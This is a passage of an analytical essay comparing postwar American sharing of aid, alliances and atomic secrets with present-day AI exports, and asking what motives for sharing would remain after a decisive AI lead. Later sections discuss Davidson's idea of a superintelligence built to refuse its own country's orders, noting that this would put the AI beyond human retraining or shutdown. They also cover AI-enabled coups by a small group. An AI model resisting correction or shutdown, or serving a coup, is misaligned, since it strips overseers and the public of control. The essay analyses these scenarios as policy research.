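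Qatar did better in the same month, when the Commerce Department agreed to let it import tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Membership of Pax Silica therefore does not entitle a country to equal treatment. Elcano had predicted that members would rank above mere customers, but in November the administration also treated members differently from one another.

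Several signatories have also pursued ties with China. Soon after signing in San Francisco, the leaders of Australia and Singapore met Chinese leaders, and Australia agreed to a dialogue with Beijing on AI safety. In July, China launched its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which has grown to 37 members, including Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups.

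### The motives officials gave

Competition with China was the reason officials gave most often for exporting AI. Fogel called it "a race America has to win", and according to the call for proposals, the programme should make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. Trade came next, and the programme's stated aims include larger foreign markets for American companies. According to CyberScoop, the executive order behind the programme also aims to "secure our continued technological dominance". In 1948 Kennan also wanted to preserve America's position, but he was prepared to pay for European recovery to do it.

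The consent of weaker states appears mainly in Pax Silica, a State Department initiative for cooperation with allies on AI and technology. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs it, said of supply chains and trusted AI that "no country can answer those questions alone" (Jewish Insider, *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration*, 2026). He was blunter with Congress, asking who would control the industrial foundations of AI and who would "be forced to depend on those who do" (New India Abroad, *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*). The United States has a practical reason to seek cooperation because it needs Dutch machines and Korean memory chips more than it needed European goods in 1948.

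Officials' statements show less sign of domestic politics or ideas as motives. The administration says it wants partner countries to benefit from AI, but the small sum it has committed suggests that this motive is weak. Sharing AI costs the United States little, though in an unusual way, since selling it brings in money and Congress does not have to vote for a large gift.

Officials have used security to justify withholding AI as well as sharing it. In the 1940s, fear of Moscow led Washington to send grain to Europe and keep the atomic bomb to itself. It could do both because grain was not a weapon. Fear of China has led the present administration to promote and restrict the same chips and models. The administration gave the same reason for offering American systems to countries that might otherwise buy Chinese ones and for requiring licences to ship chips to Indonesia, one of the markets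 where GPPi expects the exports programme to face the most competition.

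## Competing explanations of why the United States shared

The same rivalry can lead a dominant state both to share and to withhold, so rivalry alone cannot explain what the state gives away and what it keeps. Political scientists and economists have proposed broader explanations, which lead to different predictions about when a dominant state will share and for how long.

### A state large enough to pay alone

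The economist Charles Kindleberger began the modern debate with *The World in Depression* (1973). He argued that the slump of the 1930s was so severe because no country kept its market open to struggling exporters, went on lending abroad and supplied money in a panic. Britain had done this before 1914 but could no longer afford to, and the United States was unwilling. *Hegemonic Stability Theory*, a later test of the idea, quotes his conclusion that the world economy needs "a stabilizer, one stabilizer". Political scientists developed this into hegemonic stability theory, the claim that an open world economy needs one dominant state willing to bear the cost of maintaining it.

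In this theory, a stable world economy is a public good, like deterrence in Olson and Zeckhauser's account of NATO, so most countries wait for someone else to pay for it. Suppose stability costs $10 billion a year and is worth $30 billion a year to the world, and each country benefits in proportion to the size of its economy.

| Share of the world economy | Benefit to that state ($ billion) | Result if it pays the whole cost ($ billion) |
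|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12 | Gains 2 |
| 30% | 9 | Loses 1 |
| 10% | 3 | Loses 7 |

If a public good costs $10 billion a year and yields $30 billion in benefits, shared in proportion to the size of each state's economy, a state profits from paying the whole cost only if it has more than a third of the world economy. With ten states of equal size, none would pay alone, and the world would miss a net gain of $20 billion a year. A state with 40% would not have to be generous to pay, because it would come out $2 billion ahead, while the others together would get $18 billion for nothing. Game Theory 101's *Hegemonic Provision of Public Goods* also makes the point that small states get some benefits under a hegemon despite their weakness.

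Scholars who applied the theory to money credited the pre-1914 gold standard to British dominance and the Bretton Woods system to American dominance, according to *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*. They blamed the instability between the wars on the lack of a hegemon. But the United States was already the largest economy then, so size alone did not make it willing to pay. Britain is also a problem for the theory because it produced only about 9% of world output at its peak, and in the example a state of that size would lose more than $7 billion a year by paying alone. Britain's share of world trade and lending was much larger and may be the better measure, but a theory is hard to test if its supporters can choose a different measure for each case.

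Much of what the United States shared was not a public good, because the ECA could stop aid to Greece while continuing it to France. A stable dollar came closer, since any country could trade and save in dollars. Hegemonic stability theory explains the end of that arrangement fairly well, because Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold after Europe and Japan had recovered and the American share of world output had fallen.

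### Making others contribute

Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, distinguished a benevolent version of the theory, in which the hegemon pays and everyone gains, from a coercive version, in which it makes other states contribute. If the state with 40% in the example forced the others to pay $6 billion of the cost, its gain would rise from $2 billion to $8 billion and theirs would fall from $18 billion to $12 billion. The others would still be better off than without the hegemon, unless it charged them more than $18 billion. A dominant state may thus keep the world economy stable without sharing much of the gain.

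Snidal also pointed out that both versions assume states cannot act together. Two states with 30% each could split the $10 billion and gain $4 billion apiece, although neither would pay alone. Hausken and Plümper (1996) used game theory to show how several leading states might provide a public good jointly. In 1961 the United States and seven European countries tried something similar by pooling gold to hold its price at $35 an ounce, with the United States supplying half. The pool showed that a small group of states can cooperate, but it was fragile and collapsed in 1968, the year after France left.

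Robert Gilpin's version of the theory depends more on power. In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), he argued that the state that emerges strongest from a major war writes the rules to suit itself, and that they last until another state becomes strong enough to challenge them. On this view, the United States would be expected to give freely where that strengthened its position and to keep control of whatever mattered most. The American veto in the Fund fits this prediction, as does the pressure on Britain over Suez. The theory is less helpful in predicting how much Washington would give. Washington could have demanded more from Western Europe in 1948, but it let the OEEC countries discriminate against American goods. Gilpin's defenders can reply that a strong Western Europe helped American security enough to justify this concession, but the same argument could explain almost any gift.

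Robert Keohane accepted that a hegemon helps to establish cooperation but doubted that cooperation must end when the hegemon declines. He argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that international institutions give governments information about one another and make agreements easier to reach, so governments have reason to keep them. According to E-International Relations' summary of his argument, a hegemon must also adjust its own position and invest some of its power in building the institutions. Events after 1971 support him. GATT members agreed in 1979 to cut industrial tariffs by about a third, and the IMF took on a new role in the debt crises of the 1980s. But his argument assumes that the leading state still finds the institutions useful, and Washington no longer did when it disabled the WTO's appeals body.

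### Trade with allies and enemies

Joanne Gowa's *Allies, Adversaries, and International Trade* (1994) explains why a hegemon might open its market to some countries and close it to others. Trade makes both sides richer, and a richer country can afford a stronger army. A government therefore benefits more from trading with an ally than with an enemy.

Suppose a trade agreement is worth $100 million a year to each side, and the partner spends 15% of its gain on its military. If the partner is an enemy, the United States may have to spend $15 million more on its own military, so the agreement is worth $85 million to it. If the partner is an ally, the United States may be able to spend $15 million less, so the agreement is worth $115 million. Trade with the enemy is still profitable in this example, so the argument explains higher tariffs on an enemy's goods, and bans on goods with military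 uses, better than it explains a complete embargo.

The late 1940s fit Gowa's account well. Washington helped Western Europe become a stronger competitor while limiting what Marshall recipients could sell to the Soviet bloc. Gowa and Edward Mansfield found in 1993 that great powers traded more with allies than with adversaries, especially when two rival powers dominated the world. The planning of Bretton Woods fits less well, because the Americans wanted open trade with everyone and were prepared to admit the Soviet Union.

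If Gowa is right, a state without a serious enemy will care less about which countries it enriches. Consistent with this, the United States let China join the WTO in 2001, when few American officials treated it as a military rival, and began restricting its access to advanced chips two decades later. However, the theory also implies that the United States would lower tariffs on allies as competition with China intensified, yet the Trump administration raised them in 2025.

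### Binding the winner

Other states may be reluctant to cooperate with a very strong state because they fear how it will use its strength. *After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2000) describes three choices for the winner of a major war: it can dominate the other states, leave them to their own disputes, or build a lasting order that they accept. Weaker states fear both domination and abandonment. To reassure them, the winner can join treaties and organisations that limit its own future conduct, which political scientists call institutional binding. In return, the weaker states accept rules that will continue to favour the winner. The winner gives up some short-term gains to keep its advantages for longer.

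Ikenberry expects binding to go further when the gap in power is large and the states involved are democracies. A larger gap gives the leader more to offer and makes the others more eager to limit what it can do. Foreign governments can follow a democracy's debates and lobby its politicians, and he thinks its commitments are harder to abandon. He compares three settlements. In 1815 Britain wanted a general security guarantee, but the other powers were monarchies that could not make reliable promises. In 1919 an agreement was within reach, and he blames its failure largely on Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and poor use of American power. In 1945 the gap in power was wider and most of the main partners were democracies.

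Bretton Woods is the strongest case for this account. Washington offered other countries credit, votes and rules before it adopted containment, and it dropped its proposed veto over their exchange rates when they objected. NATO supports the account too, because France wanted the American commitment partly out of fear that the Americans would leave. But the same democracy, at the height of its power, planned to keep Germany poor. It also broke Roosevelt's promise of atomic cooperation with Britain, partly because Congress had never agreed to it. A vote in Congress made an American promise more credible, but Congress could also undo what a president had promised in secret.

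Ikenberry (1998), in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, applied the argument to the years after the Soviet collapse. The American alliances did not weaken, although neorealists, who explain what states do mainly by the distribution of power, had expected them to. They reasoned that without a common enemy, Europe and Japan would have more reason to guard against the United States. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry explains that the reassurance the institutions provided predated the Cold War and was partly independent of it. He also suggests that Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany in NATO partly because Western institutions made the West less likely to take advantage of them.

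This explanation relies on a distinction, described in the historian Alex Roland's review of the book, between the order the United States built to contain the communist countries and the one it built to connect itself with Europe and Japan. Only the first lost its purpose in 1991. The evidence cannot settle the question, because other explanations also predict that NATO would last. Its new members still feared Russia, and some neorealists thought the American lead was so large that no country could usefully oppose it.

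In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller (2001) praised Ikenberry's book as a successful first step but doubted that binding institutions effectively limit a hegemon's power. A good deal of the American record supports this doubt. The IMF could not make Nixon keep the dollar convertible, and NATO never had a say over the American president's use of nuclear weapons. Ikenberry himself writes that the United States tried to lock other states into the institutions while leaving itself as free as possible. Some evidence points the other way, such as George W. Bush withdrawing his steel tariffs after the WTO ruled against them. The institutions seem to have restrained Washington when obeying them required little sacrifice, and much less when the stakes were high.

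Ikenberry (2019), in *Reflections on After victory*, reconsidered the argument in light of the Iraq War, China's rise and Donald Trump's first term, which he called a "radical assault" on the postwar order. The Iraq War was a clear setback for the theory because the Bush administration invaded in 2003 without the approval of the UN Security Council. Trump's second term is a harder test. Ikenberry had argued that restraint made American power durable and acceptable to others, so he would expect Washington to lose influence after abandoning it. That loss could take years to appear, which makes the prediction hard to check in 2026.

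### Gaining from a promise not to coerce

Economists have recently turned a similar idea into a mathematical model. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, consider a hegemon that supplies something other countries want, such as a system for making international payments. (This Clayton is the economist Christopher Clayton, not the under secretary William Clayton.) The system works better when more countries use it, and each country's own alternative improves as more of its banks use that instead. The model has three stages:

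1. Each government decides whether to tax, subsidise or forbid its banks' use of the hegemon's system and of the home alternative.
2. The hegemon demands money or concessions from foreign banks and threatens to cut off any bank that refuses.
3. The banks accept or refuse, and production takes place.

The hegemon's power over a bank comes from the difference between what the bank earns with the system and what it would earn without it. Suppose a country earns $100 million a year using the hegemon's system. If it stayed out and built up its own system, it would earn $70 million. But if it joins, its own system falls into disuse and would bring in only $50 million.

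Once the country has joined, the hegemon can demand almost $50 million, because the country would lose that much by being cut off. The country would be left with about $50 million, less than if it had stayed out. Its government foresees this and forbids its banks to join, so the hegemon gets nothing. If the hegemon could promise in advance to take only $10 million, the country would join and keep $90 million, and both would gain. Any limit below $30 million would work.

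Clayton and colleagues suggest that international organisations such as the Fund and the WTO can serve as promises of this kind. They argue that the hegemon benefits from rules even if they bind nobody else. Frieden (2026), in *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics*, similarly writes that the postwar American system almost certainly improved on what came before, served central American interests, and used institutions to reassure other countries that Washington would not unduly exploit them.

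The model assumes that the hegemon can keep its promise but does not explain what makes it do so, the question on which Ikenberry and Schweller disagree. In the model, the hegemon also gains by taking less from other countries and never gives them anything, so the model fits the Bretton Woods rules much better than the Marshall Plan grants.

American atomic policy partly fits the model. Britain lost access to American information and built its own bomb, and the United States then shared its designs. But the model would have predicted a binding promise in 1946 to persuade Britain not to build a bomb, and Congress did not make one. The difference makes sense because a hegemon can cut off access to a payment system but cannot take back a bomb design once it has shared it.

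Clayton and colleagues also estimate that the United States and its partners often supply more than 80 or 90% of the international financial services a country uses. They calculate that a fall in such a share from 95 to 85% greatly reduces the hegemon's power, because even a small alternative gives other countries another option. A hegemon that overuses its power may therefore encourage the alternatives that weaken it. Clayton and colleagues suggest that the American and Chinese governments have made more threats in recent years partly because both have become less committed to the old rules.

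### The search for predominance

Melvyn Leffler and Christopher Layne put less weight on restraint and more on the wish to stay ahead. Leffler argues that American officials wanted enough strength to shape the world around them, so that no hostile power could force changes at home. Keeping European and Japanese industry out of Soviet hands served that aim. If he is right, the United States should have been generous towards industrial countries that might turn communist and much less generous towards everyone else. That fits the Marshall Plan, the debt relief for West Germany, and Kennan's advice to end commitments in China. His account does less to explain the Bretton Woods plans, which predate containment.

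Layne argues in *The Peace of Illusions* (2006) that Washington wanted to dominate Western Europe whatever the Soviet Union did. Its aims included opening European markets and preventing the region from becoming an independent power. If he is right, American policy should have changed little after the Soviet Union collapsed, and American leaders did keep NATO and enlarge it. His theory also explains why they disliked independent European nuclear forces.

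Layne's argument that the United States sought dominance is harder to reconcile with Eisenhower's wish to bring American troops home within ten years, or with the American pressure on Europeans to form a customs union and a common army. A united Western Europe would have been better able to refuse American requests. Layne can answer that Washington always expected to lead whatever Europe built, and the American insistence on military command supports him. But plans to withdraw still fit poorly with a search for dominance, even though the withdrawal never happened.

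Layne had also predicted, in his 1993 article *The Unipolar Illusion*, that new great powers would rise to balance the United States. China did, but Europe and Japan, with which Washington had shared the most, did not. Their record suggests that sharing helped prevent opposition, which is close to Ikenberry's claim. It does not show that they trusted American restraint, since both also depended on American protection.

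### The eight cases compared

The table compares the eight cases on six possible motives for sharing. "For" means the motive pushed the stronger state towards sharing, "against" means it pushed towards withholding or taking, and "both" means it did each at different times or for different groups. A dash means there is little sign of the motive.

| Case | Shared | Withheld or taken | Rival | Trading partners | Security | Consent of weaker states | Domestic politics and ideas | Low cost |
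|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bretton Woods and the British loan | Credit, cancelled Lend-Lease bills, a vote on rules | Control of the main decisions | Weakly for | For | For | For | Both | For |
| Marshall Plan | $13.3 billion, mostly grants | Final say over the money | For | For | For | For | Both | For |
| NATO | Protection, arms, a say in the Council | Military command, nuclear weapons | For | – | For | For | Both | For |
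| Occupied Germany and Japan | Food, raw materials, debt relief | At first, help with recovery | For, from 1947 | For | Both | Weakly for | Both | For |
| Soviet control of Eastern Europe | Little at first, later cheap oil | About $14 billion in plant and goods | Against | – | Against | Weakly for, after 1953 | – | Against |
| Atomic weapons | Reactors from 1954, weapons designs for Britain in 1958 | The bomb, from every ally until then | Both | – | Against | Weakly for | Against | Against, until 1958 |
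| Aid and alliances after 1991 | NATO membership, trade rules, loans, HIV treatment | Large grants to Russia, and most aid from 2025 | Weakly for | For | For | Weakly for | Both | For |
| AI models and chips | Sales, $50 million in assistance, some testing | Many chip exports, and briefly two leading models | Both | For | Both | For | – | For |

Low cost and security are the only motives that fully support sharing, at least part of the time, in all six cases where the United States shared on a large scale or tried to sell its technology widely. Neither is enough on its own to produce sharing. Helping Russia in 1992 and keeping up foreign aid in 2025 would both have cost little. Concern for security was the main reason to keep the bomb secret and one reason Moscow dismantled East German factories. Some acts of sharing within the cases, such as the loan to Mexico, also owed little to security.

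A rival was neither necessary nor sufficient for sharing. American officials planned Bretton Woods without one, and the WTO and PEPFAR came in the years between the Soviet collapse and open competition with China. Most of the other cases did involve a rival, including the two where the stronger state mostly withheld or took. Having a rival seems to have affected how much the United States shared more than whether it shared. It gave its largest grants and its strongest promise of protection when it both had a rival and needed the cooperation of governments that might otherwise fall to communists or fail to defend themselves.

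Washington's motives for sharing varied, but it usually kept the final decision and whatever would have let a recipient do without the United States. It held a veto in the Fund, approved aid through the ECA, commanded NATO's forces and kept custody of nuclear warheads. The main exceptions are the European steel mills and the rearmament of West Germany, which made American allies more capable of acting alone. Gilpin's and Layne's theories both predict this pattern. Ikenberry's allows for it, but he puts more weight on the limits Washington accepted.

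Eight cases cannot prove much about six motives. If each motive is either present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations, and eight cases can cover at most eight of them. The cases are also not independent. The United States is the stronger state in seven of the eight, and five of those seven began between 1944 and 1949. Acheson, Kennan and Vandenberg each took part in several. The failure of the British loan helped bring about the Marshall Plan, which encouraged the allies to seek an American guarantee. The evidence is probably closer to three or four separate observations than to eight.

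The result also depends on how one divides the cases. Counting the loan to Mexico, the WTO, PEPFAR and NATO's enlargement separately would make sharing without a strong rival look common, while counting dollars would show that nearly all of the sharing dates from the Cold War. The selection leaves out other dominant states, including Britain, which opened its market to foreign goods in the nineteenth century without asking most countries for anything in return.

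Judging the motives is difficult too. Frieden warns that one cannot infer a government's geopolitical goals from its behaviour or its statements, because governments choose both with other people's reactions in mind. Marshall, for example, trimmed his Harvard speech with Congress in mind. Private papers help, though officials also wrote those to persuade colleagues. Frieden also points out that domestic politics shapes what a country counts as its security.

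Changes over a year or two are better evidence than the totals in the table because fewer other circumstances changed. The House passed the Marshall Plan by a much larger majority than the British loan, which suggests that competition with a rival can win votes for generosity. American aid fell in 2025 under a new president, although the rival was the same as the year before, which suggests that a government can also decide to compete without being generous.

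## Which motives would remain after a decisive AI lead

When Congress voted for the Marshall Plan, the United States faced a rival with an enormous army, wanted customers for its exports and could not order France to accept German recovery. A country with a decisive AI lead would have no rival able to stop it and would need no one's permission. Whether it would still need customers depends on the kind of lead. A country might become militarily unbeatable while producing about a quarter of world output, as the United States does now, or it might first come to produce almost all of it. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson of Forethought, explains how one economy might become so dominant. Davidson also wrote the 2026 post that imagines the United States producing 99% of world GDP.

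Two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. Davidson argues that once AI and robots could do nearly all human work, a larger economy would grow faster than a smaller one, because economies could turn their output into more workers. Suppose two countries that do not trade produce 60% and 40% of world output, start by growing at 6% and 4% a year, and see their growth rates rise in proportion to their output. The larger country would produce about 69% of world output after ten years, 86% after fifteen, and 99% during the seventeenth year. About a month later the formula gives infinite output, so no real economy could follow it to the end.

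In Davidson's scenario, the leader, or a group of countries trading mainly with one another, must start with more than half of world output, because otherwise the rest of the world could trade together and outgrow it. The United States and its allies already produce that much, and he thinks AI could plausibly take the United States alone past half. The leader must also stop other countries from copying its technology, which he thinks would take a large, well-coordinated effort. He calls the argument speculative and is unsure whether copying would defeat it.

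GovAI gives three groups of reasons for sharing the benefits of AI. Two are altruistic: helping poorer countries grow, and helping them develop and regulate technology without outside control. The third is geopolitical and covers persuading countries to adopt safety standards, making a race less attractive, improving everyone's security and strengthening partnerships against competitors. Apart from improving security, these geopolitical reasons mostly depend on other countries being able to refuse or compete, which they could not do if one country had a decisive lead.

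### The rival

A decisive lead would by definition leave no rival, but competition would probably be fiercest just before anyone gained one. Davidson's 2026 plan for middle powers relies on this. He thinks it is unclear whether the United States or China would be first to develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), so Washington needs its allies' chips and their diplomatic and military support. He advises the allies to give that help in return for access to frontier AI and new military technology, and to be willing to supply China instead if Washington refuses. The French and Italian governments had similar leverage in 1947 without having to threaten anyone, because Washington feared that their voters would turn to communism.

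A leader might also share to persuade others to stop racing, but this motive would disappear once nobody else could win. Suppose a country has a 10% chance of winning a race worth $1 trillion, and racing costs it $40 billion. Racing is worth $60 billion to it on average, so a believable promise of $80 billion would be a better deal. But if the leader shared technology that doubled the country's chance of winning, racing would be worth $160 billion. GovAI warns of this effect, which favours sharing money over sharing AI technology.

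GovAI does suggest one reason for an extremely dominant United States to share even with its competitors. Some restricted benefits might reassure them that their basic economic and security interests would survive, which would make the world more stable. The strength of this motive depends on how much harm a frightened rival could still do. A country with nuclear missiles on submarines could do great harm, but if it can deter the leader, the lead is not yet decisive.

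Even with a decisive AI lead, the leader might still worry that somebody would catch up. In 1946 the same worry led the United States to keep atomic secrets from its allies, so it is at best a weak reason to share AI. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects leaks to fall sharply once AI systems do the research, because no human would know the important secrets. That would make it safer to sell finished products abroad, but the leader would also have less need to win over anyone who might otherwise help a rival.

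### Trading partners

Costas Arkolakis, Arnaud Costinot and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare showed in 2012 that several common models lead to the standard formula for a country's gains from trade. A country that stopped trading altogether would lose a share of its income equal to 1 − λ^(1/θ). Here λ is the share of its spending that goes on home goods, and θ is the trade elasticity, which measures how readily buyers switch between home and foreign goods. A typical value for θ is 5, which means that when foreign goods become 1% more expensive, spending on them falls by about 5% relative to spending on home goods.

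The United States spends roughly 90% of its money on its own goods, which gives it a λ of about 0.90. The fifth root of 0.90 is about 0.979, so trade is worth about 2.1% of its income. If it spent 99% at home, the fifth root would be about 0.998, and trade would be worth only 0.2%.

The 99% figure fits Davidson's scenario. If there were no trade barriers and people everywhere bought the same mix of goods, a country that made 99% of the world's goods would also spend 99% of its income on them. The rest of the world would spend only 1% of its income on its own goods and, by the formula, would lose about 60% if trade ended completely. The leader could therefore threaten to stop trading at almost no risk to itself, while the other countries could hardly risk letting it follow through. On these assumptions, the wish for paying customers, which did a lot to win business support for the British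 loan, would nearly disappear.

The main weakness of the calculation is that it treats imports as replaceable. Under the formula, a country that spent 0.1% of its income on foreign chip-making machines would lose about 0.02% of its income without them. In reality, a country that could not make such machines would soon have no new advanced chips, and it could hardly build a decisive AI lead without them. Davidson accepts that suddenly ending trade could be very costly, and in one illustration he imagines output falling to a third of its level everywhere. But he thinks a leader that already produced more than half of the world's output could bear the loss, because its economy might be doubling every year or faster. It could also replace foreign suppliers gradually. If he is right, irreplaceable imports give other countries a few years of bargaining power.

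The location of factories is a more serious objection, since most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. Davidson expects American AI systems to tell workers in Germany, for example, how to use existing machines to build robots, which would then build more robots there. The United States would produce far less than 99% of world output, and the formula would give large gains from trade for both sides. German firms might also keep most of the profit if several American AI companies competed for their business, though a single company could charge much more.

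The commercial motive therefore remains strongest if production stays spread out, which would mean a smaller American lead. CSIS's *From the Petrodollar to the Tokendollar* gives another commercial reason to spread American AI abroad. If customers everywhere paid for AI in dollars, demand for dollars would rise and the American government could borrow more cheaply. But customers who produced only 1% of world output would add little to that demand.

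### Security

A country with a decisive AI lead could still be harmed if someone abroad used AI to design a dangerous virus, or if a foreign developer lost control of a badly built system. GovAI points out that the United States already shares data on objects in orbit with other governments, including China, to prevent satellite collisions. A dominant country might likewise give away tools that detect new diseases or repair insecure software. It might also help poor countries pay for hospitals and laboratories, since an epidemic that started there could reach its own cities.

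But a country with a decisive lead could also protect itself in other ways. It could inspect foreign laboratories, forbid certain kinds of research or disable systems it considered dangerous, and other countries could not stop it. Sharing the most capable models would add to the danger, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. GovAI expects sharing to be most contentious when AI is most strategically important. Davidson, who wants to strengthen the middle powers, concedes that more centres of power would make it harder to prevent harm from weapons that favour the attacker, such as bioweapons.

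Security seems likely to remain a motive for both sharing and withholding. The leader would have reason to give other countries vaccines and secure software, but to keep general-purpose models under its own control. The United States made a similar division in the late 1940s, when it sent grain abroad but kept the bomb to itself. This division would be harder to maintain with AI, since the same system can be used for both defence and attack.

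### The consent of weaker states

In *Forging a Pax Silica*, Leicht looks for an alliance that could survive the loss of shared values. He thinks neither common principles nor strategic logic has protected Western alliances from changes in national politics, and that an alliance would be sturdier if each side supplied technology the other needed. The United States would provide advanced AI, and its allies would provide chips, minerals and advanced manufacturing. Allies would lose their unconditional assurances, but Washington would have a practical reason to keep its promises.

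Leicht also identifies the main danger to this arrangement, which is that the United States wants to bring home many of the industries for which it relies on its allies. An ally that expects to lose its American customers will not build more factories, and it may lose its advantage sooner if it shares its methods with American firms. He adds that Washington had reportedly held up a technology deal with Britain to win concessions on unrelated matters. A decisive lead would be the extreme case of what he fears, because no ally could then withhold anything important enough to change American policy. His plan could therefore help an alliance survive until such a lead, but it would not hold afterwards.

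Other proposals depend on a similar advantage. Chatham House suggests that middle powers with industrial strengths try to become indispensable in one part of the AI supply chain. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) urges them to find a bottleneck valuable enough to protect their economies. It also predicts that AI will move revenue to the countries that build it, which would leave the others with less money to support workers who lose their jobs.

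Davidson's plan is the most detailed, and he tries to cover the period after allies lose their bargaining power. In its first stage, the middle powers would keep as much economic and military strength as they could. They would host American data centres and invest in AI companies in return for guaranteed access, and use so much AI that cutting them off would be expensive for the companies. They would also build factories, robots and power supplies, and keep nuclear forces able to strike back after an attack. Later they might demand kill switches that would let them destroy the machines in American data centres if Washington withdrew access.

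The second stage applies if these measures fail. Before the United States became too strong to need anyone's cooperation, the middle powers would insist that its superintelligence be built to refuse any order to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. This would be institutional binding through an AI system instead of a treaty organisation. Americans could still become as rich as they liked, and would give up only the ability to control other countries, which Davidson thinks is not an important goal for them. In return, other countries would cooperate economically, leave the data centres alone and not threaten nuclear war.

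Davidson also describes why the United States might think this insane. The promise would hold only if Americans could not retrain the AI, switch it off, build a stronger one or bomb its data centres, so they would in effect have handed over military and political power permanently. Foreign inspectors would find the promise hard to check, because examining the AI's training would not tell them whether people and other AI systems could overpower it. Davidson expects a gradual transfer of control at best, with no clear moment after which humans could not take it back.

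The wish for consent could affect what a country did after a decisive lead, but probably only if the country had already acted on it. The economic model by Clayton and colleagues is consistent with this, because its hegemon promises restraint only to attract countries that could otherwise stay out. A leader whose partners would lose 60% of their income by staying out has much less reason to promise them anything.

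### Domestic politics and ideas

Beliefs about what a country owes to foreigners do not depend on how strong those foreigners are, so a decisive lead would not remove them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, give five reasons why everyone has a moral claim to benefit from advanced technology:

- People have human rights to necessities such as food and health care.
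- Those who can do a great deal of good have some duty to do it.
- Nobody chooses the country of their birth.
- Every invention draws on knowledge that people all over the world have built up.
- The rules of the world economy have helped to make it unequal.

In the seventeenth century, a family of London barber-surgeons developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births, and kept them secret for more than three generations. In 1959, Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin invented the modern seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use it without payment. The knowledge could have spread freely in both cases, and its owners decided whether it did.

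The five arguments would lead to different amounts of sharing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the human rights argument seems to weaken once people's basic needs are met. A leader who accepted only that argument might end extreme poverty, at little cost to itself, and keep the rest of its gains. Someone who believed that AI grew out of everybody's knowledge would probably think foreigners were entitled to more.

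The record of foreign aid gives less reason for optimism. GovAI notes that in 2023 only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations aid target of 0.7% of national income. American aid was far below the target even before the cuts of 2025. Americans who had lost their jobs to AI would also want help before it went abroad. Moral conviction helped secure funding for PEPFAR, but the programme depended heavily on a president who cared about it.

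Davidson gives a different reason to expect some restraint from the United States. Cutting off other democracies to dominate them would conflict with American beliefs in freedom and justice, and it would make Americans poorer for a time. This is a reason not to block trade rather than to make gifts, but open trade might matter more than gifts if foreigners with full access to AI could earn their own living from it.

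### Companies or the state

The effect of domestic politics would also depend on who owned the gains. If several companies sold similar AI systems, competition would lower prices, and foreign customers would receive much of the benefit without anyone intending to be generous. GovAI gives this as one reason deliberate sharing might be unnecessary. If one company had a monopoly, or the government took over AI development, the owner would decide whether foreign customers received that benefit.

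Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, prefers companies whose shares people around the world can buy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the work people do.) He points out that the United States has only about 4.2% of the world's population, so a nationalised American project would exclude the other 95.8% from ownership. Even if every American had an equal stake, he calculates that the global Gini coefficient for ownership would be 0.96, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means one person owns everything. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for current share ownership, which is also very unequal, but slightly less so.

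Buying shares doesn't directly help people with no savings, so Bostrom suggests that governments, religious organisations and charities could do it on their behalf. He also thinks existing property law may be more reliable than a new institution, partly because rich and powerful Americans would own the same shares and want to protect them. Once the United States had a decisive lead, though, foreign shareholders would have to rely on American courts and the goodwill of the American government, which could seize the company or tax away its profits.

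Companies could also promise to share before they became rich. The Windfall Clause, for example, proposes that an AI company commit to donating part of its profits above some very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of world output. The promise would cost little at first, because few companies expect to earn so much. OpenAI had a similar rule that capped its investors' returns and sent the excess to a non-profit, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. GovAI thinks such pledges are more likely to hold if they are legally binding from the start.

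A company might outgrow the rest of the world, though Davidson considers this unlikely. It would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. If it then acquired $1 trillion of machinery that could double itself every month, it would have $512 trillion nine months later, more than the roughly $400 trillion of physical capital in the rest of the world. The company's owners and managers would decide how much to share, and no government might be strong enough to tax them.

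### A leader that is not a democracy

The leader might not be a democracy, because China won the AI race or because a small group took power in the United States. The trade formula would give the same results, and epidemics would be just as dangerous. The largest change would be in domestic politics. Campaigners could press George W. Bush for PEPFAR because he needed votes, whereas a dictator has to please far fewer people.

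AI could reduce that number further. In *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, an interview published by Gultasli, Davidson warns of unprecedented concentrations of political, corporate and military power. His earlier post describes how a small group might stage a coup and then run the government and the economy with AI systems that obeyed it. Such a group could stop domestic firms from selling technology abroad, a ban that competing companies in a democracy would resist. It would also be more likely to want dominance for its own sake. The governments most able to reach 99% of world output may therefore be among the least willing to share it.

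A dictator could still choose to be generous, and would not have to persuade a legislature first. China's Global AI Governance Initiative includes shared benefits among its basic principles, although China makes such offers while competing with the United States for the same partners. But a dictator's generosity would depend on one person's wishes, and other countries could not hold the next ruler to the last one's promises. Voters can also choose a government that cuts aid, as Americans did in 2024, but they can later replace it.

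Davidson thinks the middle powers should care about American democracy because he expects a democratic United States to be more likely to keep strong alliances with other democracies. He also considers many of those democracies sturdier than the United States, so their keeping some power would make the world safer if the American system failed.

### The cost of sharing

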